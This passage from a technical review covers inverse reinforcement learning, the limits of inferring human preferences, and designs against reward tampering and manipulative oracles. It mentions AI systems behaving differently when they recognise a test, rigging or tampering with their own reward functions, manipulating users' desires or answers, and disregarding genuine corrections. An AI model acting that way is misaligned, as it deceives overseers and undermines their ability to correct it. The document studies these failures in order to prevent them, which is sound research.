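She may enjoy studying and not care about passing (e = 1, g = 0), or dislike studying and care a lot about passing (e = −1.5, g = 5). For a second course, studying adds only 10 percentage points to her chance of passing, and she studies on 27% of evenings. This gives e + 0.1g = −1, and only the second explanation fits both equations.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for the causal entropy model. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any numbers v(s) for the long-run value of being in each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both:

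R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

λ is the weight on keeping choices varied, which the researcher has to know. The policy doesn't restrict v at all, so one environment leaves one free number for each state. The refundable deposit in the example of the firm entering a market was a case of this.

Now suppose that two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The formula must give the same R for both, which usually determines R up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a test that researchers can run on the two environments. For each action a, write the block

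[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the transition probabilities. Stack the blocks for all actions. With n states, the rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown long-run values, and one always remains free because adding a constant to every reward changes no decision. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions passed this test. In some environments, it is enough to compare a patient agent with an impatient one.

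The environments also have to differ enough to outweigh errors in the data. If studying for the second course added 48 points instead of 10, an error of 0.1 in one of the log odds would shift the estimate of g by 5, which is as large as g.

Some rewards can't be inferred however many environments we compare. An extra 5 points of reward on every sunny day changes no decision, because the agent can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the environment contains such an independent variable, we can't identify the reward function no matter how many agents we observe. We may still be able to predict behaviour. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four agents under different winds was enough to work out the best policy under other winds, although the inferred rewards were wrong. Similarly, the economists' models predicted the effect of a fixed subsidy even though their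 payoffs were wrong.

Assumptions can replace some of the missing data. In a simulated investment model with random productivity, Rolland and colleagues could identify the rewards exactly by assuming they were a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another recent condition, under which data from one environment are enough to identify the rewards. For every state, the researcher must know a way of choosing among the options that would give an average reward of zero. The simplest version sets one option's payoff to zero, but in the market-entry example that assumption was false and made a cost look like a reward.

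### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

All these results assume that the behavioural model is right. A good fit in a single environment can't confirm this, because Cao and colleagues' formula gives a perfectly fitting reward function for any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the agent does not follow the assumed model, this reward function is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. Observing the agent in another environment can expose the error. If the model is right, the student should study on half of all evenings in a third course where studying adds 30 points. If she studies on 80% of them, some part of the model is wrong.

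Steinhardt and Evans discuss three kinds of mistake, one of which concerns which actions are possible. If an observer wrongly thinks that someone could have done something, she may conclude that he strongly preferred not to. With video, the observer must also decide what counts as an action. In their example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Having software label the blow as an ordinary action means assuming from the start that it reveals something about what the pilot values.

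An observer may also misjudge what a person knows. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes he knew it was closed will infer that he wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who keeps forgetting her password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts about the situation, the inferred rewards can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as his or her preferences.

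An agent's beliefs about how the world works are also unobserved. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats these beliefs as only partly identified and asks which actions an AI system might take in new conditions under each set of beliefs it could hold.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. The correct model could score 100%, but if a small flaw makes it wrong on two days, it scores lower than the false one, and choosing by accuracy would select the wrong goal. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, she would take it, but the false model would predict that she carries on with the task. A test with a shortcut would therefore distinguish the two explanations, although no such test would help with the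 smoker mentioned earlier.

A model that understands a person's goal may not predict their behaviour much better on average, because a correct account of the mechanism may help only in rare cases. Steinhardt and Evans say it is reasonable to expect such a model to predict the details better, since people work differently when they have a goal, but they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that predicted each word from the preceding ones did better than models built on trees.

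The available data make plans even harder to see. Many datasets record different people for only a short time, so two people who act differently may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Internet companies follow individuals for years but mostly see what they do online. They may record a student reading course notes every day but miss the exam and the job it led to.

### Nine days of procrastination

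Steinhardt and Evans simulated one mistaken inference. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working on it takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing it earns a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows each day. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

People often put things off like this, and *hyperbolic discounting* is one explanation. In the standard form, a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Say that k is 1 and that R is 2.4 and arrives the day after she finishes. Ignoring the tiny penalty, Alice compares:

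| Plan | Cost as she sees it today | Reward as she sees it today | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | 1 | 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Work tomorrow | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 | 0.3 |

Waiting until tomorrow looks better to her, and it does again the next day. On the last day she can no longer postpone the work, so she does it, because 0.2 is better than nothing.

Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two IRL models. The first treated her as rational apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that R was too small to justify the work, meaning she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she finished on day nine, her choices now fit the model best as a series of random mistakes, so its estimate of R returned almost to where it had started. The second model allowed for either rational planning or hyperbolic discounting,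 and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

The second model did better because somebody had thought to include procrastination. It is less clear what happens when people have a bias that nobody has included.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors each common behavioural model tolerates, given unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards requires only that the inferred rewards imply the same optimal policies as the true rewards, while the stricter one requires that they rank all possible policies in the same order.

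| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on varied choices |

A wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the rewards. The Boltzmann model also works for many other kinds of random error under the weaker standard, but it fails for Alice, who on most days is more likely to wait than to work even though working at once is best for her.

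None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. This matters because studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred rewards almost unrelated to the true ones. It follows up on their 2023 work, where they expected a nearly correct discount factor to still give roughly correct rewards.

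For example, suppose an algorithm assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.96. Depositing 960 now to receive 1,000 in the next period would then be neutral for her, so the algorithm can include any number of such exchanges in the rewards it infers. But if her true discount factor is 0.95, she loses 10 on each exchange. With enough of them, the inferred rewards would lead an assistant that uses the correct discount factor to avoid these exchanges at the expense of everything she really wants.

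Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time prefers tea, while someone who does so 49.9% of the time prefers coffee. No realistic sample would be large enough to distinguish these two people.

These are worst cases, and some seem more worrying than others. Confusing two people who are both nearly indifferent does little damage. An algorithm that favours simple reward functions might never add a huge deposit. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid part of the problem, provided that the true one stays in. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in practice, but that more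 accurate models reduce them. Modelling known biases is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can say in advance how accurate the result will be.

Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioural model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues learned it separately from the rewards and met serious practical difficulties. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that learning both together from the same behaviour has deeper problems.

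### Agents that change while someone watches

Most of this work assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human mistakes usually assume that the person keeps making them in the same way. Someone trying a new cuisine may order badly for weeks, and an algorithm that treats all her orders alike will count the early ones as evidence of her tastes. The paper studies how to infer rewards while the person is still learning.

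An agent may also behave differently because someone is observing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual identification results assume that data collection doesn't affect the agent's policy. A language model that can recognise a test violates this assumption. The student's two courses revealed her preferences because she responded only to the courses. If she had known that someone was counting her evenings at the desk and had wanted to impress them, she might have studied every evening in both courses.

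## Why is behaviour in every possible situation still not enough?

Steinhardt proposed judging an inferred preference by how well it predicts behaviour in many counterfactual worlds. In their later post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where this standard fails. Bob has smoked for years, and would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about his health, or may believe that he will relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations but may still be false. An AI assistant should probably not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL algorithms would not learn a person's true values even from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios.

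Even an observer who knows what Bob would do in every possible situation must still decide which of his preferences to go by. If Bob is in denial, the scenarios may leave out one that matters, in which he accepts the medical evidence and perhaps quits. But his behaviour there wouldn't tell the observer whether to go by the preferences of the informed Bob or the present one.

### Two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider such an observer. They describe a person by her reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Together, the planner and the reward function give her policy π:

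p(R) = π

The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out both p and R. This is like trying to find the price of an apple from receipts that show only the total for an apple and a pear.

The first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. To prove it, take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. For example, Bob may want only to become a concert pianist, but have a planner that makes him do exactly what he does now.

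Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Everything he does is exactly what he wants |
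| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Everything he does is the worst thing he could do |

### A smoker with the opposite preferences

Nobody would believe these three accounts of Bob. But even a sensible account has a mirror image that fits equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative:

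(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Replacing R with −R gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So a person with the opposite preferences and the reversed planner behaves in exactly the same way.

Suppose Bob buys a pack of cigarettes whenever it costs less than $15. The ordinary explanation is that a pack is worth $15 to him and he picks the better option. A reversed explanation also fits the same purchases: he dislikes a pack as much as the ordinary Bob likes it, enjoys parting with money, and always picks the worse option.

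| Price | Ordinary value of buying | Ordinary Bob picks the better option | Reversed value of buying | Reversed Bob picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 15 − 10 = 5 | Buys | −15 + 10 = −5 | Buys |
| $20 | 15 − 20 = −5 | Doesn't buy | −15 + 20 = 5 | Doesn't buy |

Not buying is worth zero in both cases. The two explanations also agree at every other price. They still agree if Bob makes random mistakes, because the Boltzmann formula depends on β times the value of each option, and changing the signs of both β and the value leaves the product the same.

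New environments can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity about a rational agent's rewards, but not this one. We have to assume that people generally try to get what they want, just as we had to assume that the three spam filters did better than chance.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot establish such an assumption. They compare their result to Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case.

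### What the observer loses

Both explanations predict all of Bob's purchases correctly, but the difference between them matters when a system has to act on his behalf. If his assistant buys him a pack for $10, he gains $5 under one explanation and loses $5 under the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to bound the possible harm. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret:

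max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)

In this formula, π and π′ are policies for the assistant. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. Picking the worse option gives a regret of 2, the highest possible. If the assistant picks the first option with probability q, its average regret is 2(1 − q) if the first option is better and 2q if the second is. At least one of these is 1 or more, so the assistant can't do better than tossing a coin in the worst case.

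This bound applies to an assistant that assumes nothing about the planner. An assistant could imitate Bob without inferring his rewards, but it would copy his mistakes. To do better than him, it needs to infer what he wants.

### Would it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this preference would not select the right pair:

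1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, so it is close to the minimum.
2. It takes only two minus signs to reverse a pair, so a reasonable pair and its reversal are about equally complex.
3. A reasonable pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes.

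The first two steps hold in any programming language where these basic operations are short. The third is a conjecture. The evidence cited for it includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias that seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each offer was due to the bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

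Critics of the third step reply that the simplest pair may be the right one. Perhaps the shortest program that produces Bob's behaviour works by applying his real planner to his real goals. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and a few extra lines. Physicists still find it useful to prefer simple theories, even though someone could invent degenerate laws of physics, such as a list of everything that ever happens.

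This reply shows that the third step is unproven, but it is less convincing against the reversal. Suppose the shortest program gives each of Bob's options a number and picks the lowest. The number could be a cost that he sensibly minimises or a reward that he perversely minimises. The program is the same in both cases, so we can't use its length to tell which is right. Physicists also have to choose signs, and they could call the electron's charge positive without doing any harm, but an assistant that gets the sign of Bob's preferences wrong will work against him.

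### Looking inside the agent

The reversal concerns only behaviour, but examining how an agent makes its decisions would not settle the question by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he will. Her algorithm would show whether she relied on the cards or on his behaviour only if we knew what each part of it represented. In a later talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent with boxes for knowledge and preferences that both feed into its actions, and the two boxes could be swapped if their labels were erased.

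*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a language model's internal activity to find out whether its bad moves come from false beliefs, bad preferences or a failure to act on either. The study covers 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, in a simple grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to go that way anyway. Calling this a failure to act on its belief assumes that the model preferred to complete the task it was given, since a model that preferred to hit walls would have made the same moves.

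### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an algorithm could learn the planner from data, so that researchers wouldn't have to list every bias in advance. They accepted that this requires assumptions, one of which was that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a reversed planner can be equally consistent, so they also assumed either that they knew what the person wanted in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

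They simulated 12 agents moving around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also made random mistakes. A neural network had to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would have collected by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

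| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent always takes the best action | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a nearly optimal one | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner without either kind of help | −4% to 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an extra assumption about what the agents wanted or how well they planned.

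The neural network also planned imprecisely. For an agent that always acted optimally, an exact planner scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. However, the exact planner averaged only 72% over all 12 agents, so it seems to have an advantage only when its assumptions are nearly right. Nobody could calculate these scores for real people, because their true rewards would be unknown.

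Knowing someone's bias can help researchers infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers, revealing her preference.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tell language models what to value, then test whether the preferences inferred from the models' decisions match. If they don't match, the inference may be wrong, or the model may not have adopted the preferences it was given.

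### Choices after reflection

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices come closer to their true values when they have taken time to think, consulted experts or tried out the options. On this view, an AI system should predict what a person would choose after enough reflection. This prediction is counterfactual, because the person may never reflect in these ways.

Someone must also choose the conditions for reflection. Bob might reach one conclusion after a month of reading medical studies and another after a month with friends who smoke. Reflection also doesn't rule out the reversed Bob, who would think carefully and then choose the worse option. We still have to assume that reflection brings people's choices closer to what they want, but this is easier to believe than that all their choices are nearly rational.

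The conditions would also have to rule out manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could change what people want to something easier to satisfy. If the new desires were easy enough to satisfy, the change might increase the system's expected reward even if it assigned a low probability to those desires being a person's real preferences.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, separates what people value for its own sake from what they value for its expected effects. Suppose that Bob gets 2 units of pleasure from smoking and that a serious illness would cost him 50. If he believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, its total value to him is

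2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.5

If it really raises the risk by ten points, the value becomes

2 − 0.10 × 50 = −3

The person's basic values are the same in both calculations. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should use a person's actual beliefs or more accurate ones.

His approach can also infer values that people have never had a chance to show. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because we assume that he values his health. If we know that a man hates anchovies, we can guess that he picked up a can of them by mistake. To make these inferences, we need some prior knowledge of what people want, and the theorem shows that we can't get it from behaviour alone.

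### Stating normative assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for a small set of normative assumptions that would let an algorithm infer the rest from data. People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) expresses such an assumption as a numerical limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best possible, then keeps every reward function that satisfies all these limits. A simple version for Bob would assume that he likes money and never loses more than $2 on a decision. Since he buys below $15 and not above it, a pack must then be worth between $13 and $17 to him. If his addiction makes him buy packs that are worth nothing to him, the true value is outside this range, and observing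 more of his purchases won't reveal the error.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding more people never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that under certain conditions the set is nearly right even if nobody in the data behaves almost optimally. But these guarantees hold only if the stated limits are loose enough to include the true reward function.

We can infer less if we make the weaker assumption that a person's average loss shrinks towards zero as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that, in general, we can then infer only her preferred action in each situation. If a diner eventually settles on dumplings, we can infer that they are her favourite, but not whether she prefers noodles to soup.

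Armstrong also hoped to use psychology research, which contains many written judgements about what is and isn't a bias. He thought a system would need some initial assumptions to use it, and guessed that the first 2% of the work might be hard and the rest easy. Language models have since learned from large amounts of such text, and researchers now use them to help infer people's goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what someone prefers and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates.

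Researchers still have to decide what to ask the model for. The instructions to the model in *AutoToM* (2025) include a normative assumption, written in plain English, that people are very unlikely to act against their beliefs unless their goal is to hinder someone.

The model may also introduce its own assumptions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational behaviour than people showed. Human observers also tend to expect others to act rationally.

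This bias could greatly change what we infer about Bob. Suppose he is equally likely, as far as we know, to enjoy smoking or to want to quit. If smokers who enjoy it buy a pack 95% of the time and those who want to quit buy one 60% of the time, seeing him buy one pack leaves a 39% chance that he wants to quit. A language model that estimated that people who want to quit buy only 5% of the time would put that chance at 5%.

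The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may predict people better. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports such progress, but cautions that a model can match people's choices without making decisions as they do. Knowing how people evaluate each other's choices may be more useful for judging mistakes than predicting the choices themselves. A model that reproduced these evaluations well would still need a rule for cases where people disagree.

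### What do people's values refer to?

Another difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. People want strangers to actually be happy, not just look happy.

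Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she notices a mass grave in a news photograph, but not if the killings never appear in the pictures. The system may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. Her behaviour also can't show how much she values the happiness of people her choices will never affect.

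Steinhardt worried that the AI system's model might be misspecified. Wentworth adds that the person's own model might be too, and the designers can't choose that model. Suppose a widow wants her husband's ghost to be happy. The system may make bad predictions if it adopts her model of the world, but her wish doesn't refer to anything in a more accurate model without ghosts.

*Natural Latents* offers a partial answer by giving conditions under which one agent's latent variables can be translated into another's, and these need to hold only approximately. These conditions might help a system identify what someone means by "tree", because trees form a pattern that different observers can recognise, but "ghost" may not match anything in the world.

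A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that the right translation depends partly on the person's preferences. People sometimes discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond. The widow might want to honour her husband's memory in some other way, or she might not want an AI to correct her belief at all.

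## How have counterfactuals been used to learn what a designer intends?

People can tell an AI system what they want by writing a reward function, answering its questions or rating its work, so it does not have to infer their goals only by watching them. But they may forget something important, the system may influence their answers, or they may not know what it has done. To deal with these problems, researchers have proposed several designs based on what people would have said under other conditions.

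### Treating a written reward as evidence

Suppose Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. On a new map the shortest route crosses lava, and the robot drives into it because its reward function doesn't penalise lava.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about her goal rather than as a definition of it. The robot considers which reward function she would have written if her goal had been different. If she had hated lava, she might well have written the same one, because lava made no difference on her test maps. So the absence of lava from her reward function doesn't show that she is indifferent to it.

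Let w be Alice's true goal, w̃ the reward function she wrote, and M the training environment. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β V)

where V is the average true reward that the robot would collect in M by pursuing w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to the choice of a reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as it did for the hurried driver.

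For example, suppose Alice's test map has two routes, one with 12 steps on dirt and one with 10 steps, four of them on grass. She can write "keep off the grass" or "take the shortest route". Each step lowers her utility by 1. The robot considers it equally likely that each grass square lowers it by an extra 1 or by nothing extra, and β is 1.

| Alice's true goal | Value of the dirt route | Value of the grass route | Chance that she writes "keep off the grass" |
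|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 | −12 | −14 | 88% |
| Grass costs nothing | −12 | −10 | 12% |

When Alice writes "keep off the grass", the robot's probability that she minds grass rises from 50% to 88%. Its beliefs about lava don't change, because lava doesn't affect any of these numbers.

The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximised average reward would cross it to save one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of the goals it still considered plausible. This robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better.

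They tested the method in a simulated grid. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the squares on the test maps. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. It also did better when its two sensors had always agreed in training but one of them registered lava as the target. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the reward function was a linear formula fitted to those measurements. All the methods had much more trouble when the reward function relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, partly because it was fairly likely to label some of the lava as target. No human designer took part in any of these tests.

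The model allows Alice to make random mistakes but not systematic ones. If she doesn't mind grass but copied the penalty from an old project, the robot will still be 88% sure that she minds it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a follow-up in which the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment and the robot combines them. This made the designer's task easier and improved performance. But if Alice copied her grass penalty into the reward functions for three maps like this one, a robot that assumed independent errors would be 99.8% sure that she minds grass.

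The robot also can't infer a goal that its prior rules out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear reward functions. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, perhaps no linear function of those values would come close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to linear rewards but keeps the assumption that the designer's reward function leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training. That assumption is normative because it determines which parts of the reward function the robot may treat as mistakes.

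### Removing the system's influence on the answer

Alice finishes her reward function before the robot sets off. Other systems keep learning what people want while they act, so they may be able to influence what they learn.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine. A child who knows that the mother would say banking and the father medicine will ask the mother. The child will still ask her if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. In that case, the child gives up a point under both goals to get the easier one.

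A learning process is *riggable* if the system's actions can change the reward function that it will learn on average. It is *influenceable* if the reward function depends on the system's actions and not only on facts about the world that those actions reveal. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
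|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | No | No |

In the second row, the choice of parent may change the answer, but the chance of hearing "banking" is 50% either way.

A process can cause trouble even if it isn't riggable. Suppose a chess program earns a reward for winning, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward for losing instead. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the rewarded result, so the process isn't riggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

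Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to remove the system's influence over its reward function. If a designer tells a system to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, the system could write its own and put it in the envelope. The designer can instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own, but doing so won't tell it what would otherwise have been there.

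To apply this idea, the designer chooses a default policy π₀. For each possible environment μ, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

where h is a history of actions and observations. The formula gives what the system would have learned by following π₀, and the system's real actions don't appear in it.

Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid containing the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each move costs 0.1, and the default policy is to visit the mother. The table shows the average reward under the career she would name:

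| Parents' answers | What the standard system does | Its reward | Reward with the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard system makes an unnecessary trip to get an answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids asking because it predicts that either parent would say medicine. Until it asks, it gives each career half the weight, and half the reward for banking is greater than the full reward for medicine.

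The experiment illustrates these failures well, but it favors the counterfactual system, because Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct and the system is built to learn that answer. If the father were the better judge, the default policy would be the wrong one.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such designs with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary design, one path runs from the system's action through its reward function to its reward, so the system may gain by tampering with the reward function. The counterfactual design evaluates the real state of the world using the reward function that would have existed if the system had followed a safe policy. No path leads from the system's real actions to that reward function.

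One example is a robot whose initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds. Its user will correct this if the robot visits her, but the robot can also change the settings itself and earn rewards for both. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, and the robot has learned how she makes corrections. It can then predict that she would have told it to collect diamonds if it had followed the safe policy, so it collects diamonds.

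The prediction is a counterfactual in the strict sense, and the robot can make it only if the causes of the user's corrections work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. The guarantee also requires that the reward function doesn't directly affect anything outside the system. Even then, the robot may have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate her forcefully to find out.

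The system may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner tells it never to carry vases again. If the robot's default policy, meant to prevent manipulation, is to stay in its dock, it could disregard her because she would not have said this had it stayed there. If the robot gave her good medical information that changed her mind about what she wanted, it could disregard her new preference for the same reason.

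### Predicting answers that nobody gives or reads

An *oracle*, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Its answers can still change what happens. Suppose a company will earn a profit of 6 if nobody makes a forecast, but a published forecast of x changes the profit to

0.7 × 6 + 0.6x

A forecast of 6 is wrong because it leads to a profit of 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore have a reason to forecast 10.5, and a more capable one might choose answers that manipulate its users.

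Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if people read it, F is the outcome, and o is the forecast. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it can't gain by influencing them. Its best forecast is E(F | I = 1), which is 6 for this company.

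They trained a small neural network on 26 invented companies that respond to forecasts in this way. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This is the intended result, because a published forecast predicts what would happen if nobody saw it. Such a forecast is most useful as a warning, when people want to act on it to stop it from coming true.

The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the draw hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up training but makes the oracle less useful. Someone must also be able to check the hidden answers. The oracle can learn from a forecast of whether a treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment after the draw has hidden the forecast. Nobody may then put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would be forecasting a world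 in which people read the second one's answer.

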